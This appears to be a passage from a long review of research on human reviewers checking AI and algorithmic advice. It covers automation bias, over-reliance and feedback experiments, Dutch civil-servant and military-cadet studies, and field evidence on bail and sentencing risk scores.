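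Ten other people answered the same questions with web searches and no AI. They averaged 73%, but two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 freelancers who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all the freelancers. GPT-4's answers may have pulled both good and bad researchers towards GPT-4's own score. Ten people are too few to establish this, and the experimenters recruited them separately instead of assigning them at random. If GPT-4's answers did have this effect, an office that gives everyone the same adviser may help its weakest reviewers but lose what its best ones could have added.

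People also follow bad advice on problems they could solve. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants, using puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Participants had an AI assistant that answered some puzzles accurately and others incorrectly. According to Kyle Orland's article for Ars Technica, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, they accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. Using the assistant also raised their confidence, even after it had led them to a wrong answer, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign of whether they have checked anything.

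*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026) reports a slightly less discouraging result. Seeing the model's two candidate answers to a hard question raised participants' accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right. On questions it had got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Participants usually adopted the model's wrong answers, but they may have missed many of those questions anyway.

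### Which errors people catch, and who catches them

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested checking on a larger scale and with a more clerical task. They showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and asked whether the figure was right. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those seven figures were wrong. A participant who accepted every figure would have scored 43%, and the average participant scored about 67%, so review helped a great deal here.

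Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged an error, and they let more wrong figures through than the others did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this as an example of automation bias. But the extra work also discouraged people from "correcting" figures that were already right, and overall accuracy did not fall. In the accuracy condition, this means both *c* and *f* went down. If software is usually right, requiring a reason for each override might raise accuracy while letting through more of the errors that hurt claimants.

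The kind of error made a bigger difference. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. In one table, the AI's figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of participants accepted it. A benefits officer has to catch a similar error of understanding when a summary gets every date right but misapplies the rule on household income. An office that judged its reviewers by the typing errors they caught would overestimate how well they catch legal errors.

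Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who liked AI and automation missed more errors, and sceptics were more accurate overall. The sceptics may have done better partly because more than half of the figures in the experiment were wrong. They also rejected more correct figures, so they might have been less accurate than the others if the AI had been right 95% of the time.

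People can adopt an AI's preferences as well as its factual errors. In a hiring experiment that the University of Washington (2025) describes, participants chose between candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that 528 people took part, choosing for 16 kinds of job. Their choices showed little racial bias when they had no recommendations, but they followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. Since they had shown so little bias without the AI, they were not simply using it to justify prejudices they would have acted on anyway.

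### How earlier reliance affects later checking

Most of these experiments last less than an hour, while an official may use the same software for years. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own research on how reliance builds up over time. People came to rely more on an assistant that gave them direct answers than on one that supported their own deliberation. This reliance made them worse at noticing even obvious errors when the assistant later gave wrong guidance. The article gives no figures, so an agency cannot use it to estimate how fast vigilance declines.

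Beck and colleagues looked for a related effect and did not find it. Participants whose first three figures were all correct later missed about as many errors as participants whose first three were all wrong. Three tables may be too few to change anyone's habits, so the two findings may be compatible. Together they suggest that reliance grows with long use rather than from a good first impression.

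Long use of AI advice may also weaken people's own skill at the task. The MIT Media Lab had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again, and then judged new items without help. According to Conner-Simons's *Your brain on AI*, the chatbot initially made them 21% more accurate, but by the fourth week they were 15% worse at spotting fake news on their own than they had been at the start. MIT News reports that roughly a quarter of them felt they were improving even as their performance declined. The sample is small, so the percentages could easily be off. ConsumerAffairs' *Could AI be making it harder to think for yourself?* describes experiments with more than 1,200 participants in which AI help raised performance at first, but people then tended to do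 worse when they had to continue without it.

Bainbridge expected operators' skills to fade over years of watching a machine. If these results hold up, some of the decline starts within weeks, and people are not good judges of whether their own skills have started to fade. An agency would therefore have to test its reviewers on cases with known errors rather than rely on their self-assessments.

### Explanations and stated confidence

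Designers have often tried to help reviewers by showing them an explanation of the AI's answer or its confidence level. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average, and advised researchers to spend less effort on them.

An explanation can help if it makes the AI's mistake easy to see. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), an AI traced routes that sometimes passed over a wall. People followed its wrong advice less often when the explanation highlighted where the route crossed the wall than when the error was harder to spot. This comparison involved only 31 people, but there is a convincing reason for the result: people will check an explanation if checking takes less work than solving the problem themselves. For the welfare officer, a summary that links each statement to a page in the file would be easy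 enough to check, unlike several paragraphs of fluent reasoning. The links would still not help her with the hospital letter that the summary left out.

Another option is to show people the evidence an AI has found but not its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people check facts in cases where the AI had low confidence. When people saw only the evidence and the search results, they were right 79.3% of the time in cases the AI had judged correctly, against 71.3% without help. In cases the AI had misjudged, they were right 64.0% of the time, against 61.5% without help, a difference that could be chance. Other kinds of help, including some that showed the AI's verdict, raised accuracy more when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong, so they produced no overall gain. Withholding the verdict looks better where a reviewer is supposed to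 be a safeguard, because it avoided that harm while keeping some of the benefit.

Breaking up the task seems to lose more accuracy when the model is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* also had people answer smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer. This avoided the pattern in which help worked only when the model was right. But on questions the model got right, these participants scored 25.1 points lower than people who saw its two candidate answers, and lower than people with no help.

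### Feedback

Reviewers might do better if they found out afterwards whether they had been right. With this in mind, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 2024 review's 74 studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a separate paper from the one on tiebreakers. The typical study had one session of 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the 74 gave participants the correct answer after each case.

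In the studies without feedback, people working with AI scored 0.17 below whichever of the two did better alone. In those with feedback, they scored 0.12 above it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, the average was −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. Berger and colleagues infer that people need feedback to learn which explanations to trust, and that researchers have been too pessimistic because they have mostly tested people who had no chance to learn.

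This is a reasonable criticism of the older experiments, but it does not yet show that feedback works. The positive figure comes from 24 results, and its interval, −0.18 to 0.48, includes a loss. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies that gave feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. Shaw and Nave's third experiment combined feedback with a payment for each item, and faulty AI answers still lowered accuracy.

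Feedback is also hard to provide outside the laboratory. Berger and colleagues note that people learn badly when it is late or unreliable. If the welfare officer wrongly stops a man's payments, she may learn of it months later from a tribunal, or never if he does not appeal. She could instead practise on old cases where a full, independent investigation has since established the right answer.

### Deciding first and considering both sides

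Having people form a view before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance and can also make their decisions more accurate, according to studies cited in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025).

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer is not enough, however. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiments all made an estimate first and still deferred too much to the model. Participants in the MIT study judged the news items alone before talking to the chatbot, and their unaided judgments still got worse. Neither study had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so deciding first may have reduced the problem without removing it. A quick guess about an unfamiliar question is also easy to abandon. An official who has read the file and written down her reasons would have more reason to stand by her judgment than someone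 who has set a slider to 55%.

Recchia and colleagues also showed half of the people in their first experiment the model's best arguments for both possible answers. This group moved less towards the model's preferred answer and was more accurate when that answer was wrong. It scored 73% overall, against 69% for the others, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. The group's stated confidence also matched its accuracy less closely. In the second experiment, half of the freelancers received a list of research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. The list did not help, and experts judged that only about 40% of the questions would have led a layperson in a useful direction. Reviewers who ask a model how to check its work still depend on the model for ideas about where it might have gone wrong.

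### Training on known errors

Some evidence supports training people on a particular system's weaknesses. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses to people improved their joint performance on a simulated control task. General warnings look less promising. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a teaching guide, lists a preprint by Puppart and Aru whose title reports that short AI-literacy training does not reduce over-reliance. A difference would make sense, because a warning that "AI makes mistakes" doesn't help the officer decide which of her thirty summaries to doubt, while "this system sometimes mixes up people with similar names" does. Specific training works only for known faults, and it needs revising whenever the supplier changes the model.

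### Paid participants and professionals

One objection to these findings is that participants in online experiments have no expertise and no stake in the answer. They may rush through the tasks, whereas an official has training, professional pride and a real claimant to think about.

Ziadeh and Knoche's survey gives the objection some support. Of the studies they examined for automation bias, nine found it and four did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who judged matters such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others used people with relevant expertise on tasks that did not match their work. The survey describes the evidence of bias as much weaker in three more, which tested experts on realistic tasks. (These groups add up to ten studies rather than nine, so one of the survey's counts is wrong.) All four studies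 that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field.

This tally covers about thirteen studies and does not measure how much smaller the bias is. Most of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than checking a present fact, so task difficulty could explain some of the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues, who had far more data, found that the type of participant did not significantly affect how well people and AI did together.

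The objection is partly about motivation and partly about knowledge, and the evidence for the claim about motivation is weaker. A bonus did not improve accuracy in Beck and colleagues' experiment, though it was only 75 pence and went only to the top tenth of participants. Recchia and colleagues offered their freelancers much more, and the freelancers still became more confident in wrong answers. Knowledge seems to matter more, since Beck and colleagues' participants caught most of the errors that anyone could see but missed most of those that required an understanding of the rules.

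Expertise reduces over-reliance on AI advice but does not eliminate it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave the same teaching decisions to tutors and to online participants. When the AI's label was wrong and came without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and online participants 75.5%. Some of these mistakes would have happened without the AI, but people who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

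Experts may also be better at catching bad advice than at noticing missing advice. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), domain experts labelled passages of text, and software suggested some of the labels. The median expert accepted only 17% of the wrong suggestions. But when a passage needed a label and the software suggested none, experts using the software labelled it 58% of the time, compared with 74% for experts working without it. If benefits officers behave the same way, an office that audited only the suggestions they accepted would conclude that they were checking carefully, and would miss the problems they overlooked when the software suggested nothing.

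## Experiments with civil servants, soldiers and security experts

Some researchers have recruited people who take official or professional decisions, or soon will, and have given them tasks closer to public work.

### The Dutch teacher experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked people to act as board members of a Dutch high school. The school had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep two, so each participant chose one to let go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The researchers told everyone that the score had proved 95% accurate. Roughly half read that an algorithm had produced it, and the rest read that consultants had.

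The scores and written evaluations always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, had a positive or mixed evaluation, and one of her colleagues had the negative one. Participants followed the score if they dismissed the teacher who scored 4.

The experiments tested for automation bias by checking whether people followed the score more often when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought the same score came from a human expert. They do not measure how often people accept wrong advice. Following the score was not necessarily a mistake, because the scenario has no correct answer, and a board that believed the 95% figure might have had good reason to trust the score. Earlier studies of risk scores in criminal justice had compared algorithmic advice only with no advice, so they could not show whether people would have followed the same advice from a human expert.

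The participants in the first two studies, in early 2020, were ordinary citizens. They are plausible decision-makers here because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers. The participants in the third study, in February 2021, were civil servants from ministries, local government, defence and the police. The table shows how many participants followed the score.

| Study | Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from human experts | Lowest-scoring teacher has Dutch surname | Lowest-scoring teacher has Moroccan surname |
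|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| 2 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

None of the studies found automation bias in this sense. The differences in the first two could easily be due to chance, even after the researchers combined them. However, the researchers estimate that the combined sample could reliably detect only gaps of about five percentage points or more. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow human experts. In all three studies, more than three-quarters of participants let go the teacher with the negative written evaluation, whether the score came from an algorithm or a human expert.

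The last two columns show the tests of selective adherence. In studies 2 and 3, the teacher with the lowest score had either a typical Dutch surname or the name El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. This comparison includes only participants of Dutch descent. In study 2, citizens were more likely to act on the low score when the teacher was called El Amrani.

That result is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in the predicted direction alone (p = 0.042, against 0.083 on the usual two-sided test). Most of the difference also came from people who thought human experts had produced the score. In that group, the Moroccan surname raised the share who followed the score from 6.2% to 12.9%, compared with a rise from 10.6% to 11.6% among people who thought an algorithm had produced it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected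 the algorithm to make the bias worse by giving prejudice an objective-looking justification, but found no sign of that. The contrast between the two groups could be due to chance, so the study does not show that algorithms reduce the bias. It also offers little direct evidence that people adhere selectively to algorithmic advice in particular.

The stereotype effect reversed among the civil servants in study 3. They were significantly less likely to act on the low score when the teacher was called El Amrani, for both sources of advice.

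Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the reason was that the childcare benefits scandal had made the civil servants alert to discrimination. The Dutch government had resigned a few weeks earlier over the scandal, which involved an algorithm that used nationality to flag families for fraud checks. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider two other explanations less plausible. One is that professional training helps civil servants overcome prejudice. The other is that participants wanted to look unprejudiced, perhaps more so because the survey panel had links to the government.

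The design cannot show which explanation is right. Every civil servant answered after the scandal, so there is no earlier group to compare them with, and study 3 differed from study 2 in its participants and survey panel as well as its date. Another result fits the scandal explanation. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the human experts, a difference that could be due to chance. But this result concerns distrust of algorithms, not the effect of the surname, and people who follow news about government algorithms may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

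### Professionals who oversee a biased AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, cites the Dutch paper among research showing that people rely on AI selectively, to support what they already believe. That fits the results for citizens in study 2, but not those for civil servants. Gaudeul and colleagues ran their experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to test the assumption in EU law that human oversight can stop a biased AI from discriminating.

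First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played applicants for jobs and loans. They added up numbers for five minutes and, in a separate game, decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

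Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made twelve choices between two applicants. About a third had no AI, a third a fair model and a third a generic one. The researchers told the generic-model group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

Participants gave the models little weight. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. Most would have earned more by following the model every time. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that these professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

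The discriminatory model still changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals somewhat favoured women when deciding alone, but discriminated against them with the generic model, which strongly favoured men. With the fair model, the gender gap disappeared but bias by nationality remained. Reviewers can therefore override a system often and still pass on its bias, because even a weak influence adds up if it is always in the same direction. If it changed one decision in twenty, an office with 10,000 applications would decide 500 of them differently, mostly to the disadvantage of the same groups.

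The experiment also tested whether AI advice makes people act more on their own biases. Participants stated beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred, and these preferences affected their choices about equally whether they used either model or none. Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the generic model more often when it favored the same kinds of applicant as they did. This is not strong evidence of selective adherence, because people who ignored the model completely would also have agreed with it more often in those cases.

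The failure of oversight is harder to judge because participants earned more by choosing applicants who performed well, and earned nothing for being fair. The generic models were also more accurate, at about 91–92% against 84.5% for the fair ones, though the researchers did not check these figures on a separate set of applicants. The payment scheme therefore rewarded professionals for following the discriminatory model. Reviewers might resist such a model if their employer rewarded fairness, but the experiment didn't test this. A real bank has a similar conflict of interest, however. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants described their role as representing their employer's perspective, and did not say they were willing to challenge its guidelines.

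### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Military users may have only seconds to judge a recommendation. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a task junior military staff might perform. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds, each showing a partly obscured aircraft for seven or ten seconds.

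In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation and then kept or changed their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background in AI to distrust it, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to judge it best. The results fit this pattern. Participants changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time at the lowest level of AI knowledge and experience, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. However, few people were near the top, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants got full marks on both questions about AI.

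A changed answer may be an improvement, so these rates do not measure automation bias directly. The results for people who did badly in the practice rounds are better evidence. As their background in AI increased, the share of their changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one, rather than the reverse, rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. This suggests that familiarity with AI helps people tell good advice from bad.

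Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz later repeated the experiment with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 cadets, tested in May 2025, with 702 members of the original public sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The main analysis covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer themselves. It counts switching to a wrong recommendation as automation bias, and not following a correct one as algorithm aversion.

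| | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias, share of trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Algorithm aversion, share of trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it is wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The first two rows appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong. The last row is the better guide to how people respond to an AI's mistakes, because it comes from a regression that covers only wrong advice and adjusts for differences between the groups. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

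The aversion figures are harder to trust. The paper concludes that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, but the number of trials suggests that the count includes rounds in which the AI confirmed the participant's first answer. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 1,560 rounds would have had AI advice, and the paper counts 1,592. If so, somebody who started with the right answer and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice. About half of the recommendations should have been correct, so an aversion figure of 45% would mean that people "rejected" some 90% of the correct ones, and much of that is probably simple agreement.

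The paper tentatively credits the cadets' training but acknowledges that it cannot prove this. The cadets took the survey three years after the public did, at a single American academy, and may have cared more about a task they might one day have to do for real. They also scored 77% in practice, against the public's 52%. The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, background in AI, trust in AI, age and sex, but none of those factors predicted who would follow wrong advice. Although the cadets knew much more about AI than the public, people with more background in AI were no less likely to be misled in this analysis. This fits poorly with Horowitz and Kahn's earlier finding, and leaves military training, motivation and the selection of cadets as possible explanations.

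Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. This did not help the cadets in the experiment, because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, but in real operations a system's test record should affect how much officers trust it.

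Neither group showed a clear preference for AI over human advice. In the full sample of 9,000, people changed their answers most often for a well-tested human analyst, but preferred the AI when both were still in testing. These findings and the Dutch results give little reason to think that people defer to advice simply because it comes from a machine.

The aircraft experiments could detect errors of commission but not errors of omission, because participants could not revise their first answer in rounds without a recommendation. The cadets are students, and the paper calls for similar tests of sergeants and mid-career officers.

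### From a short scenario to a real office

Short invented scenarios like these, known as vignettes, help researchers isolate one influence on a decision. The Dutch researchers could change only the surname in a file, whereas real teachers with different surnames also differ in their records, schools and pupils. With enough participants, researchers can also use vignettes to detect a bias that nobody would notice in their own decisions.

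The main thing missing from vignettes is people's working conditions. The cadets took about 12 minutes to complete the whole survey. The Dutch participants had three teachers to consider, and the evidence against the score was on the same screen. The welfare officer would have to search a long file for it, with other cases waiting. The seven-second limit in the aircraft task creates a different kind of pressure from the fatigue of a long day's caseload. People in a busy office may therefore follow bad advice more often than the low rates in these experiments suggest.

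Anonymous participants also risk little by disagreeing with the software. An official who wrongly overrides a score may have to explain why, while one who followed it can cite the score in their defence. After a public scandal, though, following the score may be the riskier choice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc modelled their task on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite her good reputation. Around nine in ten of their participants would have kept the teacher in her position, so individuals' choices in a survey are not a safe basis for predicting what a school system will do.

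Unlike a participant working alone at a computer, officials work with colleagues and under standing procedures. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the Patriot missile system contributed to three deaths, and note that the military's established practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

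Familiarity with a system may matter too. Researchers first documented automation bias among pilots and medical staff, who work with reliable machines every day, while many of the Dutch participants had never heard of a public body using an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that this unfamiliarity is why they did not find the bias, and warn that officials may defer more as they get used to systems that usually work. Officials need feedback to learn from experience when a system is wrong. The hiring and lending professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed were concerned that they had no way to learn how their own choices or the AI's had turned out.

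## Field studies of risk scores in courts and child protection

Courts and child protection agencies have used risk scores for years, so researchers can study decisions that officials made about real people. Most of these scores are far simpler than a language model and add up points for a few facts about a person's record. But as in the welfare officer's case, software estimates a risk and a person decides what to do about it.

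### How a risk score reaches a judge

After an arrest in the United States, a court official decides whether the person can go home until the trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, officials called commissioners choose between a signature bond, which costs the person nothing, and cash bail, which the person must deposit to get out of jail. In some cases, commissioners receive a Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses nine factors covering age, the current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. It scores the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags the risk of violent crime. A second formula combines the scores and flag with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

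According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, commissioners do not have to follow the assessment's recommendation. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing for a man who had missed a court date and faced several charges, including one from a fight with his fiancée. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail. The commissioner called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, saying he would go along with the assessment.

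*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where judges usually decide before the hearing, based on a written report. The hearing generally lasts less than five minutes, and the defendant attends by video. The report shows the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. It also includes information that the algorithm does not use, such as a description of the charges, whether the defendant is homeless and any concerns noted by a pretrial officer. A judge can override the recommendation for any reason.

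### The missing outcomes

A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial and avoid new crimes only if the judge releases him. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of those 80 miss court or commit a new crime. The court knows about those 12, but it doesn't know how many of the 20 detained defendants would have returned for trial and committed no crime.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They cannot solve it by assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score, because a judge may have detained someone for a good reason that the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness. The missing outcomes can decide the result. When Angelova and colleagues assumed first that every detained defendant would have behaved well, and then that every one would have behaved badly, the share of judges who did worse than the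 algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a second difficulty, the omitted payoff problem. Judges may have aims besides preventing crime, such as giving a punishment that fits the offence, so a decision that looks like a bad prediction may not have been an attempt at prediction.

### The Dane County trial

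Random assignment avoids part of the first problem. Dane County ran what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the first randomised field trial of how risk scores affect judicial decisions. The trial randomised hearings, so the same commissioner saw the PSA in about half of the cases and decided the rest without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those in the trial.

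The researchers counted a decision as wrong if it imposed cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then got into trouble. The first kind of mistake cannot be observed directly, but randomisation let them tell whether it became more or less common. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the same unknown number in each would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If 600 such people get signature bonds in one group and 580 in the other, the second group must contain 20 more people who had to post bail unnecessarily, however many would have stayed out of trouble.

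The table compares the commissioners' decisions with the PSA's recommendations, which the researchers calculated for every case.

| | Commissioner did not see the PSA | Commissioner saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Decision was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Decision was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Commissioner imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

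Commissioners who could not see the PSA still matched it 70% of the time, so a high rate of agreement with software does not show that people are deferring to it. Seeing the recommendation raised the rate by 5.6 percentage points. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the figure for commissioners who saw the PSA, but it appears to be for those who did not.) The total amount of cash bail hardly changed, so the PSA mainly affected who had to pay.

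In the trial, seeing the PSA did not make the commissioners significantly more accurate about missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Their accuracy did not change significantly for men, women, white people or non-white people either.

The comparison with the PSA alone is less certain, because no group had its bail set by formula. If the PSA recommended a signature bond and the commissioner imposed cash bail, nobody knows how the person would have behaved without cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results the PSA alone could have had. Even at best, following it would have led to unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the commissioners' decisions did. Its overall error rate was also significantly higher for new violent crime. They got a similar result for unnecessary bail when they had Llama 3 decide from the same facts.

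The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while commissioners imposed it in about 25%, so some of the PSA's extra mistakes came from a stricter cut-off. Because a more lenient cut-off might have done better, these results do not show that the commissioners were better at telling risky people from safe ones. The comparison also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. For violent crime, commissioners deciding alone were clearly preferable if an unnecessary bail order was at least 0.35 times as harmful as a signature bond for someone who went on to commit a violent crime. Below that ratio, the results were inconclusive.

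The null result has two possible weaknesses. A commissioner who sees the PSA in half of her cases may learn how it works and apply the same reasoning to the others, which would hide some of its effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests partly to make this less likely. Their method also assumes that the PSA affects defendants only through the commissioner's decision. The man in the PBS story heard the commissioner mention the PSA, but this probably didn't change how he behaved afterwards.

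The final results, which cover hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, make chance a less likely explanation. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that the PSA changed decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% got a signature bond when commissioners saw the PSA and 58% when they did not. But 28% of all people in the PSA group committed a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

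Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest two reasons. One is that the PSA was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If so, even a perfect score could have changed the outcome only for that 5%, and many of the bail decisions that Ben-Michael and colleagues count as correct prevented no misbehavior.

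The wider literature has similar results but weaker methods. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had "at most modest" effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite a review of six pretrial tools whose AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who gets into trouble than to one who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also cite a review of 22 observational studies, which found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

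### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but it found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. An earlier version of the paper reports that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were becoming dependent on them.

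According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient sentences than the score implied, while Black defendants got harsher ones. Some of the judges' overrides may have been reasonable. A judge may think that a young offender deserves a second chance even though youth raises his predicted risk, and sentencing law lets her consider more than risk. This reasoning does not justify the harsher sentences for Black defendants.

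In a simulation, strictly following the recommendations would have led to shorter sentences and less imprisonment, with slightly more reoffending. The simulation assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges were imprisoning people for good reasons that the score missed, the increase in reoffending would have been larger.

### Separating good overrides from bad ones

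Bail is a better place to test overrides, because judges in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied may legally consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

A high override rate may only mean that a judge is more lenient than the people who set the cut-off. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they estimated the outcome if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. Her actual outcome would match that estimate if she had followed the algorithm's ranking and only moved the cut-off, so any difference must come from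 ranking defendants differently.

She will have detained some of those low scorers, so their outcomes are missing. But the court in effect assigns cases to judges at random, by who is on shift, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Suppose, with invented figures, that 15% of the low scorers released got into trouble under judges who released 85% of them, and 17% did under judges who released 95%. Extending that trend suggests that 18% would have got into trouble if all had been released. If 20% of the low scorers our judge released got into trouble, her overrides made the result two points worse. The researchers made this kind of estimate at many different cut-offs, and several ways of extending the trend gave similar answers.

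On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new crimes by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm alone, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm alone. Synergy also requires that judges do better with the algorithm's advice than without it, which the study did not measure.

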